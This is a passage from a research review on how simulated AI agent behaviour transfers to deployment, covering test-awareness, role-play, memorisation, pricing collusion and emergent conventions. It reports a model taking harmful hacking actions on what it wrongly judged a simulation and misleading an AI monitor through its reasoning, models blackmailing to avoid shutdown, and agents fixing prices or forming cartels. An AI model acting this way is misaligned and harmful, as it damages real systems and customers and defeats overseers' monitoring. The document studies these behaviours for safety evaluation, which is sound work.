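Anthropic at first accepted the models' stated beliefs as an explanation, but later decided it had relied on them too much. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

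Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there, which helps separate what a model says it believes from what makes it act. Adding stronger evidence that the situation was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned the plan only after an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

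The research model responded more strongly to beliefs placed in its reasoning. From the point where it had recognized a real company, it backed off in 5.5% of unedited continuations. It backed off in all continuations when Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement called it a simulation. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed Opus 4.7's behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of continuations in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%.

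So an agent that mistakes the real world for a game may act as it would in the game, and b in the formula isn't always zero. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute, because many training environments are simulations and models may learn to assume they are in one when in doubt. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Since this was true, it is hard to know from these runs what the models would do in a real situation.

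The incidents are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. There were only seven runs, all in exercises that told the models to break into something. A purchasing agent would not normally get such instructions, but it might encounter a broken payment page, and a similar problem led the flight-booking agent to conclude that it was in a demo.

Each incident also involved a single agent, so none shows what a group would do. A mistaken belief might spread between agents, however, as one did from Mythos 5 to an AI monitor. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to believe that the environment was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

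### Playing the part a scenario suggests

An agent can behave artificially even when it doesn't suspect a test. Language models learn to continue text in fitting ways, and a scenario may suggest how the agent should act. Li and Tao note that developers of social simulations usually optimize agents to stay in character, which may strengthen this tendency. Role-play therefore biases results towards what the scenario implies. Agents cast as rival generals may be too hostile, and agents cast as friendly neighbors too cooperative.

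In the blackmail experiments of 2025, which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, models sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In the best-known version, the agent learns from emails that the man who plans to replace it is having an affair. The deadline is close, and the only person who could help is on a plane. Each detail makes blackmail a more natural next step in the story, so we can't infer from the high rates in this scenario how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

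Researchers can test for role-play by changing the story while keeping the incentives the same. They might hide the secret among hundreds of dull messages, or give the agents neutral job titles instead of dramatic ones. They can also add a harmless way to reach the goal. In SayDo, adding one lowered the rate of unsafe actions in the step-by-step settings from 40% to 25%, so some of the unsafe behavior depended on the tasks having no safe way to finish.

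Deployed agents are given roles too. If a company tells its agent to be a ruthless negotiator, ruthless behaviour in a simulation with the same prompt is a useful warning, even if the model is only playing a role. The behaviour is an artefact of the simulation if nothing in deployment would suggest that role to the model.

### Repeating what the model has read

Memorization biases results towards published findings. Bin Tareaf tested for it by altering the payoffs of familiar games. Researchers can also test for it by disguising the game or by comparing agents with human results published after the model's training.

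Memorization is a serious flaw when simulations are used to support claims about people. If simulated agents reject low offers as often as human players only because the model memorized the human rate, the match provides no new evidence about people.

A deployed agent that runs on the same model as the simulated one has the same textbook knowledge. If that knowledge leads it to reject a supplier's low offer, the supplier loses the sale, just as it would if the agent had worked out its answer from scratch. A researcher who wants to predict the deployed agent's behavior therefore has no reason to remove the knowledge from the simulated agent, since that would make the two less alike.

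A simulation has to trigger the same learned associations as the deployment. A table of payoffs may trigger what a model learned about the prisoner's dilemma, while a folder of invoices with the same incentives may not. If agents cooperate when they see the table but undercut one another when they see the invoices, the result with invoices is a better guide to how a purchasing agent will behave. Researchers should therefore present the incentives in the form that deployed agents will encounter, especially when the game is well known.

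## When does collusion between simulated pricing agents carry over to real markets?

Pricing experiments are closer to a real job than most simulated games are. The agents see past prices and sales, much as a shop's pricing software would, and set the next price. Several research groups have found that language model agents in this position charge more than competing sellers would, even though nobody told them to. The best-known experiments gave every seller the same software and information. Later experiments varied both, and the results changed a great deal.

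### The Bertrand game

Most of the experiments use a repeated Bertrand pricing game. In each round, every seller sets a price without knowing what the others will charge. Customers then decide where to buy, and each seller earns its margin on every unit it sells. If the goods are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. If the goods differ, some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer, so competition leaves prices further above cost.

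Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, took a market with two different goods from an earlier study by Calvano and colleagues (2020). Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same market. With 100 potential customers, the number who buy from seller i is

qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1)

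Here pᵢ is seller i's price in dollars, the sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs its seller $1.

Researchers compare the agents' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of both sellers would charge to maximize their joint profit. The formula gives these results for one of the two sellers:

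| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $1.47 | 47 | $22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | 36 | $33.7 |
| Undercutting a rival that charges $1.92 | $1.66 | 62 | $41.2 |

The rival in the last row earns only about $20, so the four profits rank in the same order as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma.

As in the repeated version of that game, the threat of punishment can stop sellers from undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 until one undercuts, and the competitive price ever after. Undercutting then earns $41.2 once and $22.3 in every later round, instead of $33.7 each time. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times that of the round before, it does better by keeping its price high when

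δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.40

Even fairly impatient sellers can therefore hold the monopoly price without communicating, which is tacit collusion. But they have to notice each other's price cuts. Keppo and colleagues derive a version of the condition in which a rival detects a cut only with probability ρ. The denominator then becomes (41.2 − 33.7) + ρ × (33.7 − 22.3), so if rivals notice one cut in ten, δ has to be at least 0.87.

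The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that particular sellers will reach them. Two sellers that always charge $1.47 are also in equilibrium, so researchers have to run the game to see what a given pair of agents does.

### Pricing programs before language models

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a much simpler kind of AI. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a value for every price it might charge after every pair of prices from the previous round. After each round it updates one entry:

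Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the last pair of prices, p is the price just charged, π is the profit it brought, and the final term is the value of the best price in the new situation s′. α sets how fast the program learns. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, less often as it learns. Two such programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. Each also responded to a price cut by lowering its own price, then gradually raised it again over several rounds, much like the punishment in the theory.

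Critics doubted that pricing programs would collude outside the laboratory. The programs need very long training, and competitors can easily exploit them once they are trained. Keppo and colleagues, for example, trained Q-learning programs until the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take more than 11 years at one price change an hour. Other researchers found that the high prices depended on how the programs explored, their learning settings, and whether both sellers used the same algorithm.

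In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had settled near the competitive price. This shows that learning algorithms don't always collude. It doesn't refute Calvano and colleagues, because the study left out Q-learning and used identical goods, which make undercutting more profitable.

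There is also evidence from a real market. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Programs that had learned not to undercut one another could produce this result, but so could a program that quickly follows its rival's price, because a station gains little from a discount that the other matches within minutes. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and may have done so when they expected margins to rise. The study is still the best evidence that software can raise prices outside a simulation, although the software did not use language models.

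### Two copies of GPT-4

Language models need no such training before they can set prices, which removes one of the critics' objections. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other. GPT-4 had priced best when they tested several models as the only seller in a market. In each round, an agent received its cost, its notes to itself, and the last 100 rounds of both agents' prices and its own sales and profits. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

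The agents' main instruction was to maximize long-run profit. One version of the prompt also included an instruction not to do anything that undermined profitability, while the other included a statement that sellers who charge less than a competitor usually sell more. Each version had 21 runs of 300 rounds.

Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but clearly higher with the first, where profits came close to those of a monopoly. In some runs the price exceeded the monopoly price, which no cartel would choose, so part of the excess was probably bad pricing rather than successful cooperation. The reminder about lower prices added no new information, since agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more. The difference between the prompts is therefore close to a representation change, which should have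 had little effect.

The choice of language can matter too. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) also found prices above the competitive level in a market with two sellers, and they report that results differed between English and Portuguese.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence warning against price wars raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, in a market with a unit cost of $1. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements erased the original notes, so the erasure can't explain why the effects were opposite. Fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, seems to keep these agents from cutting prices.

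The evidence that the agents punish each other's price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one agent predicted a price about 1 cent lower from the other in the next round. With the second, the predicted drop was about 0.2 cents. If agents respond to large cuts in the same proportion, a seller that drops its price from $1.92 to $1.66 for one round gains about $7 and loses less than $3 afterwards, so the response would not deter a seller that compared the two. The agents may react much more strongly to a cut that large, but these averages can't show whether they do. Or they may avoid price wars because their training data describes price wars as ruinous, whether or not the rival would start one. Researchers could test how strongly agents retaliate by forcing one agent to cut its price and recording what the other does.

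Knowing why agents keep prices high helps predict whether prices will stay high, though the reason makes little difference to customers while they do. If a credible threat of retaliation deters undercutting, prices would hold even against an agent looking for a chance to undercut. But if the agents are merely reluctant to undercut, prices might fall as soon as one seller uses a different prompt or a model more willing to do so.

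GPT-4 is very old now, but the latest version of the paper, from 2026, reports that the result still holds with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. The result also held with random changes in demand, goods of unequal appeal, and pairs of different pricing agents.

### Unequal sellers

Keppo and colleagues asked what happens when the sellers are less alike. Their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to run themselves. A patient agent's prompt set δ at 0.95, and a short-sighted one's set it at 0, so that only the current round's profit counted. A run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if that never happened. Each condition had ten runs:

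| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% |
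| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. In one run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 throughout. The other tried raising its price, got no response, and settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. But a difference in model size hardly affected the final price. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow.

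The figure for five sellers is misleading because Keppo and colleagues measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives lower competitive prices for more sellers, about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Groups of three, four and five agents charged 46%, 23% and 15% more than the competitive price for their number of sellers. Three sellers therefore did even better than they appear to in the table, and their price of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three. Five sellers never settled on a common price, so extra competitors did make coordination harder, but customers still paid well above the competitive price.

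The figures for five sellers and for the Q-learners also slightly understate the average price, because Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest price in the final round for runs that never settled.

The result of pairing a language model with a Q-learner depends on how the Q-learner was trained. In this case, it had trained only against another Q-learner, never against a language model. A program that had spent years in a market with language model agents might have learned to follow them. Fish and colleagues also found that high prices persisted with a mixture of pricing agents, which is another reason not to assume that any difference in software protects customers.

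Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, agents with unequal patience charged 36% more, and agents with unequal data charged 42% more. These overcharges were much larger than with DeepSeek-R1, but unequal patience and unequal data again lowered prices.

They then told GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, without explaining how. Two patient agents now charged about $1.04, 29% below the competitive price and barely above cost. A short instruction can therefore have a large effect, but this one isn't a practical remedy. At $1.04 each seller earns about $2 per round from 100 potential customers, compared with $22 under ordinary competition, so a company would soon delete the instruction. Short-sighted agents charged almost the same price without the instruction, which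 suggests that the model was avoiding high prices altogether rather than working out the competitive one. In the market with unequal data, the same instruction brought prices to within 2% of the competitive level.

Sellers could also affect each other through the training of a language model they share. The experiments exclude this possibility, because Fish and colleagues made sure that OpenAI would not train its models on what their agents wrote. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse mathematically what can happen when two sellers use the same language model and it continues to learn. In their analysis, large batches of training data make collusion more likely to last, because they even out random fluctuations that might otherwise move the market towards competition.

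### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues kept the agents' goals much the same but varied how companies might connect a language model to a shop. In one set-up, which followed Fish and colleagues, the agent read the raw record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. In the other, it read a summary of its own results without the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices, and ordinary software used those probabilities to draw prices until the next update. The second set-up is much cheaper to run because it calls the model less often.

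When two agents of the first kind sold identical goods, customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% when both agents were of the second kind.

The set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers returned to the market with different goods and changed one thing at a time. They measured prices on a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price. Letting the agent output probabilities instead of a single price left the price level near 1. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved it, and so did replacing the raw record with a summary. Using the complete second set-up lowered it to 0.13. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs and the results differed widely between runs.

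The agents' notes also changed. When agents had the raw record and could see the rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When they had summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, at most 6% did, as an agent that never sees its rival's prices has little reason to think about retaliation.

A company might therefore accidentally make its market more competitive by summarizing old sales data to save money. But hiding prices did not always help competition. In one run, an agent with the raw record faced one that set probabilities every round and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. The second agent stayed just below its rival's price most of the time and earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 rounds. The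 average price was well above the competitive level.

This result comes from only one run, as do all of Bichler and colleagues' results for mixed markets and for markets with more than two sellers. In the markets with more than two sellers, three agents with raw records cycled between high and low prices, while four settled at the highest price allowed. That contradicts the pattern in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, but with a single run of each, we can't tell whether the number of sellers caused the difference.

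Companies will also choose set-ups partly by how much profit each one earns. In Bichler and colleagues' replicated tests, the cheap set-up took about 71% of the profit when it competed with four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 rounds, by undercutting them while they were still learning. The first companies to adopt language models may therefore lower prices, even if prices later rise because their competitors adopt them too. An experiment with two identical agents can't show this early effect, since every company in it already uses a language model.

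### Agents that can talk

All these agents could communicate only through prices. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost could also talk over a private channel. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic also reports collusion when it removed the channel, citing the fact that the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching prices are weak evidence on their own, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price under perfect competition. To tell the two apart, one has to know how far the common price was above the wholesale cost. The agreed minimum prices are stronger evidence, since the agents stated what they were doing.

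Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, is less tightly controlled but closer to running a business. Each agent runs its own vending machine in the same location as the others and has to find suppliers and manage stock as well as set prices. Futurism describes a round in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

Training appears to influence such behavior. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic removed this training after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, the version with a single business, and found no clear cases of the misconduct it had seen in earlier models. The new model was also worse at business. It fell for more scams, negotiated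 worse deals and finished the simulated year with about $3,000 at the highest effort setting, compared with about $10,900 for Opus 4.7.

None of this shows that removing the training ended the cartels. That claim isn't in the system card, and a test with one business can't support it because there are no competitors to fix prices with. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the training.

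*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' own account, reports that the model once turned down a plan to raise prices together because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought the model refused mostly to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had objected on ethical grounds. An agent that refuses to collude in a simulation because it expects to be punished may collude in a real shop if it expects nobody to check.

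The improvement didn't last either. Andon Labs reports that in a later Arena round with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Test results for one version are evidently a poor guide to how the next will behave, especially when the training that makes a model commercially useful may also make it more willing to collude.

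### High prices and unlawful collusion

Economists and lawyers use the word collusion differently. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning programs producing prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, so a seller is generally allowed to charge a high price because it expects its rival to do the same. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word collusion for this reason.

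Managers who did what the agents did in Anthropic's private channel would clearly be breaking the law. Two GPT-4 agents that keep their prices high without communicating might break no law, even if their customers pay just as much. An investigator also couldn't easily find intent. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel, it replied that it wouldn't. Merchants who got the same answer could all act in good faith and still end up with agents that keep prices high.

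Regulators can more easily act against arrangements that make collusion possible. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing software, and see support for this approach in their experiment with unequal data. However, that experiment withheld a competitor's past prices, which anyone can collect from many online shops. It supports the general idea that agents need to observe each other to collude, but it doesn't measure what a ban on sharing confidential data would achieve.

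Excessive prices are also much harder to recognize in a real market. In a simulation, the researchers know the costs and the demand formula, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly. A regulator sees only that two shops charge $1.80, which could reflect a rise in wholesale prices.

### From one market to the average

The average overcharge is a weighted sum over the different kinds of market, like the deployed failure rate calculated earlier. Suppose that 20% of markets have two patient agents with the same information, 50% have agents with unequal data, and 30% pair an agent with a Q-learner that keeps learning. These shares are invented, but with Keppo and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1 they give

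0.2 × 22% + 0.5 × 7% + 0.3 × 8% = 10.3%

The average customer in these markets would pay about 10% more than the competitive price, less than half of the headline figure of 22%.

Other weights would keep the result between 7% and 22%, but a different model can move it outside that range. If the first two figures come from GPT-5-mini and the third stays the same, the total is 0.2 × 57% + 0.5 × 42% + 0.3 × 8%, or about 35%. So researchers need to know which models sellers use as well as what kinds of markets the sellers are in. The weights should also reflect how much customers spend, because a 7% overcharge on airline tickets costs them more than a 22% overcharge on bottled water.

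Very little of the necessary evidence exists. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2016 study that found automatic pricing programs were widespread on Amazon's marketplace, long before sellers could use language models. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools with generative AI, and AI pricing jobs have grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs. None of this shows how many markets have several competitors using language model pricing agents, or what those agents see.

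We can guess some weights from how markets work. Online shops usually display their prices, so sellers there can usually see what their rivals charge. The 50% share for unequal data is therefore probably too high for online shops, though it may be too low for goods sold under private contracts. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial systems in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. None of the experiments described here included such a person, who might stop a cartel or might approve every profitable suggestion.

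Marketplaces and companies that sell pricing software could supply much better data. A marketplace can see which sellers change their prices automatically and how quickly they respond to one another. A software company knows which model its customers use and whether any of those customers compete with each other. Bichler and colleagues recommend that sellers record the model version, the prompt, what the agent saw, the price it recommended and any changes a person made. With such records from a sample of markets, researchers could estimate the weights and then simulate the most common combinations.

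They would still be comparing prices with a theoretical ideal, whereas customers want to know whether they will pay more than they do now. People don't always price competitively either. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), which found that managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled ones started more price wars. Replacing the first kind of manager with an agent might change prices little, but replacing the second kind could end a price war that benefited customers. To measure the effect on prices, researchers need data from before and after the agents took over, in markets where one seller adopted them and in markets where all did. The petrol station study came close to this for an earlier generation of software.

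## Do conventions and norms that form in simulation also form among deployed agents?

Agents might coordinate without a contract on file names, message formats or how much to share with strangers, as two sellers do when they match each other's high price. Researchers often call any such agreement a norm, but many of their experiments show only a convention. A convention is one of several equally good options that members of a group choose because the others choose it, such as driving on the right. Nobody gains by departing from it, so it lasts without enforcement. A norm is something that members expect of one another but may be tempted not to do, such as waiting in a queue, and they may punish anyone who breaks it. To show that agents have a norm, a researcher has to give one of them a reason to break it and see how the others react.

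### The naming game

The usual experiment on conventions is the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name without a leader and without seeing the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population of, normally, 24.
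2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five interactions.
3. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent learns what the other chose, and the program picks a new pair.

The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a population. An agent that has just matched with one partner will probably meet a different one next, who may have settled on another letter. Even so, populations running on each of the four models tested converged on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

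Some letters won far more often than others, which would not happen if they were interchangeable. This was partly because individual agents already preferred certain letters on their first move. When the list included the whole alphabet, they preferred A, and populations always settled on it.

A population can also favor a letter that its members don't favor individually. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history, it chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The preference appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q next only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M about 56% of the time. Each success with M then made another more likely, and the population usually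 settled on M.

### Larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how this collective bias depends on the number of agents. With two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the game with populations far too large to run on the model itself. In smaller tests, these simulations gave nearly the same results as calling the model every time.

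GPT-4o had no clear preference between "White" and "African" as a name on its first move. How often its populations settled on "African" depended on their size:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches early on can decide which convention a small group adopts, but in a large group chance averages out and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides it. A developer would therefore find no preference when testing one agent and a mild preference when testing ten, but a thousand agents would make the same choice every time. Groups can even reverse an individual agent's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned the other way.

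Which word a population settles on also depends on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". These results show that testing a single agent can fail to reveal what a group will choose. They don't show that groups of agents would discriminate against anyone, because the words had no meaning in the game.

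### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with a population that had only ever seen one letter and added agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the other agents switched.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. With Llama 3, committed agents making up 2% of the population, or about one agent in 48, could overturn the weaker of two conventions. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger one took a 67% majority. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker convention with no committed agents. Experiments with people have put the threshold at around 25%.

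These percentages are not fully comparable because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions and the others five, and agents with shorter memories forget the old convention more easily. For most models, the researchers also counted only conventions that were overturned within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models in SILICA, a set of simulations used to compare agents with people. Two switched at 20% and the other five needed 30% or more.

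### Did the agents remember the experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents worked anything out among themselves. They point to a rule in the simulation's code that reduces an agent's options to the last matching name after a success, which would make it trivial that agents repeat that name. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such experiments. They gave 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Convergence alone can't show whether agents are reproducing a known result or coordinating independently, because both would produce the same data.

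In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the rule is a standard part of the naming game. It explains why two agents stick to a name, but not why 24 agents end up with the same one. The rule probably made little difference, since Llama 3.1 repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time when it could have switched.

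To test for recall, they asked the models whether they were playing with one player or a population, and every answer was one player. A model that followed its own advice for two players would always keep its first successful name, which would split the population into groups using different names. They add that an agent reproducing the textbook outcome would not abandon an established name just because a minority used another, and that the favored name differs between models.

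The last of these points is the most persuasive, because nobody could have predicted from a textbook that Llama 3.1 would prefer M to Q. Convergence is much easier to explain without any discovery by the agents, since a population will converge if its agents follow a simple rule that a model could have learned anywhere, such as using the name that recent partners used most.

Recall matters less here than it would in a study of people, because Flint Ashery and colleagues say that their agents don't stand in for human participants. But a deployed agent may never see a prompt that resembles a coordination game.

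### What shuffling the names showed

Bin Tareaf ran the naming game with 12 models in a similar set-up, with 24 agents and ten names. A convention counted as established once agents had matched in 95% of the last 50 interactions. Six models reached this standard at the 50th interaction, the earliest possible. In the five cases with a full record, both agents in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list, although only one pair in ten would match by chance. Bin Tareaf at first concluded, wrongly, that the agents were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one.

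But all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program had recorded any unreadable answer as the first name. In a new version, each agent got its own order, and unreadable answers became random names. Seven of the eight models tested still converged in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. (Bin Tareaf also writes that R1-Distill, the one reasoning model, took no longer than before, which is hard to square with that range.)

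The shared order therefore caused much of the instant agreement in SILICA. This doesn't undermine the result from Flint Ashery and colleagues, who shuffled the letters from the start. It also doesn't settle their dispute with Barrie and Törnberg, because a model can recognize the game just as easily when the names are reordered.

The shuffled groups mostly settled on the same name as before, so the agents also shared a preference for the name itself. Such a preference can produce agreement without any interaction. Suppose each agent picks a favorite name with probability p and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine. Two agents then match with probability

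p² + (1 − p)² / 9

If agents choose names independently and each picks the favored name with probability p, the share of pairs that match is 10% when p is 10% and about 50% when p is 70%. When p is 97.5%, about 95% of pairs match, which meets SILICA's standard for a convention. Strictly speaking, this isn't a convention, because the agents don't choose the name in response to what others choose. The matching branch names in Anthropic's coding experiment may be a similar case. Experiments with committed minorities provide better evidence of a real convention, since they show that agents give up a name once enough others stop using it.

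### A thousand agents in agreement

In August 2026 several news reports, including *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), described a thousand AI agents reaching agreement on their own. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in August 2026 under a slightly different title.

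Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, chosen at random. The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the current opinions of all the others, and asks for a new one. The agents have no memory and earn no points. The researchers found that nearly all of the ten models followed the same curve. If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

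P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With a β of 3.75, which describes GPT-4 Turbo well, an agent picks the first opinion about 82% of the time, and the majority grows. With a β of 0.8, which is below the dividing line of 1, it does so about 58% of the time, and the majority shrinks.

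Complete agreement requires a stronger force. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent still departs from the majority with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents averages about N × e^(−2β) departures each time all of them choose again. This average falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, a threshold of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force weakened as the group grew. Llama 3 70B agents stopped reaching agreement in a reasonable time in groups of about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of about 80. The estimated limit was about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence for groups of 1,000 is thin. The April 2025 version of the paper reports only one run with GPT-4 Turbo and an estimate of β for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

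Large groups struggled to agree in the thousand-agent experiment but agreed more predictably in the naming game, most likely because of how much each agent could see. An agent in the thousand-agent experiment had to read 999 opinions, while an agent in the naming game remembered five interactions, however large the population was. A marketplace that shows every agent what all the others chose resembles the thousand-agent experiment, and private messages between pairs resemble the naming game.

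Neither experiment had a wrong answer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports that conformity can push individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state, based on group simulations that used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Each agent's choice depended on both its own leaning and the pull of the majority.

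### Norms that agents enforce

In all these experiments, an agent had nothing to gain by breaking with the group. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, by Cross, Haber and Yamins, studies games in which an agent could gain by doing so. They first added parts to a scaffold for GPT-4o until the agents reproduced the results of two human experiments, then used the scaffold to predict what would happen under new conditions.

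In one of the games, an observer sees a player keep $10 instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. With the simplest scaffold, every agent punished. Giving the agents different personas made their choices vary as people's do. People also trust punishers more than non-punishers, but the agents did so only after the researchers also added a step that prompted each agent to think about its partner's intentions.

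In the other experiment, groups of four contributed to a common fund. In some conditions, agents could also warn others about a player or vote to exclude someone for a round. The scaffold from the punishment game reproduced three of the six human patterns, and five with an added prompt to think about long-term earnings. Like people, agents contributed more when they could warn others, and still more when they could also exclude someone.

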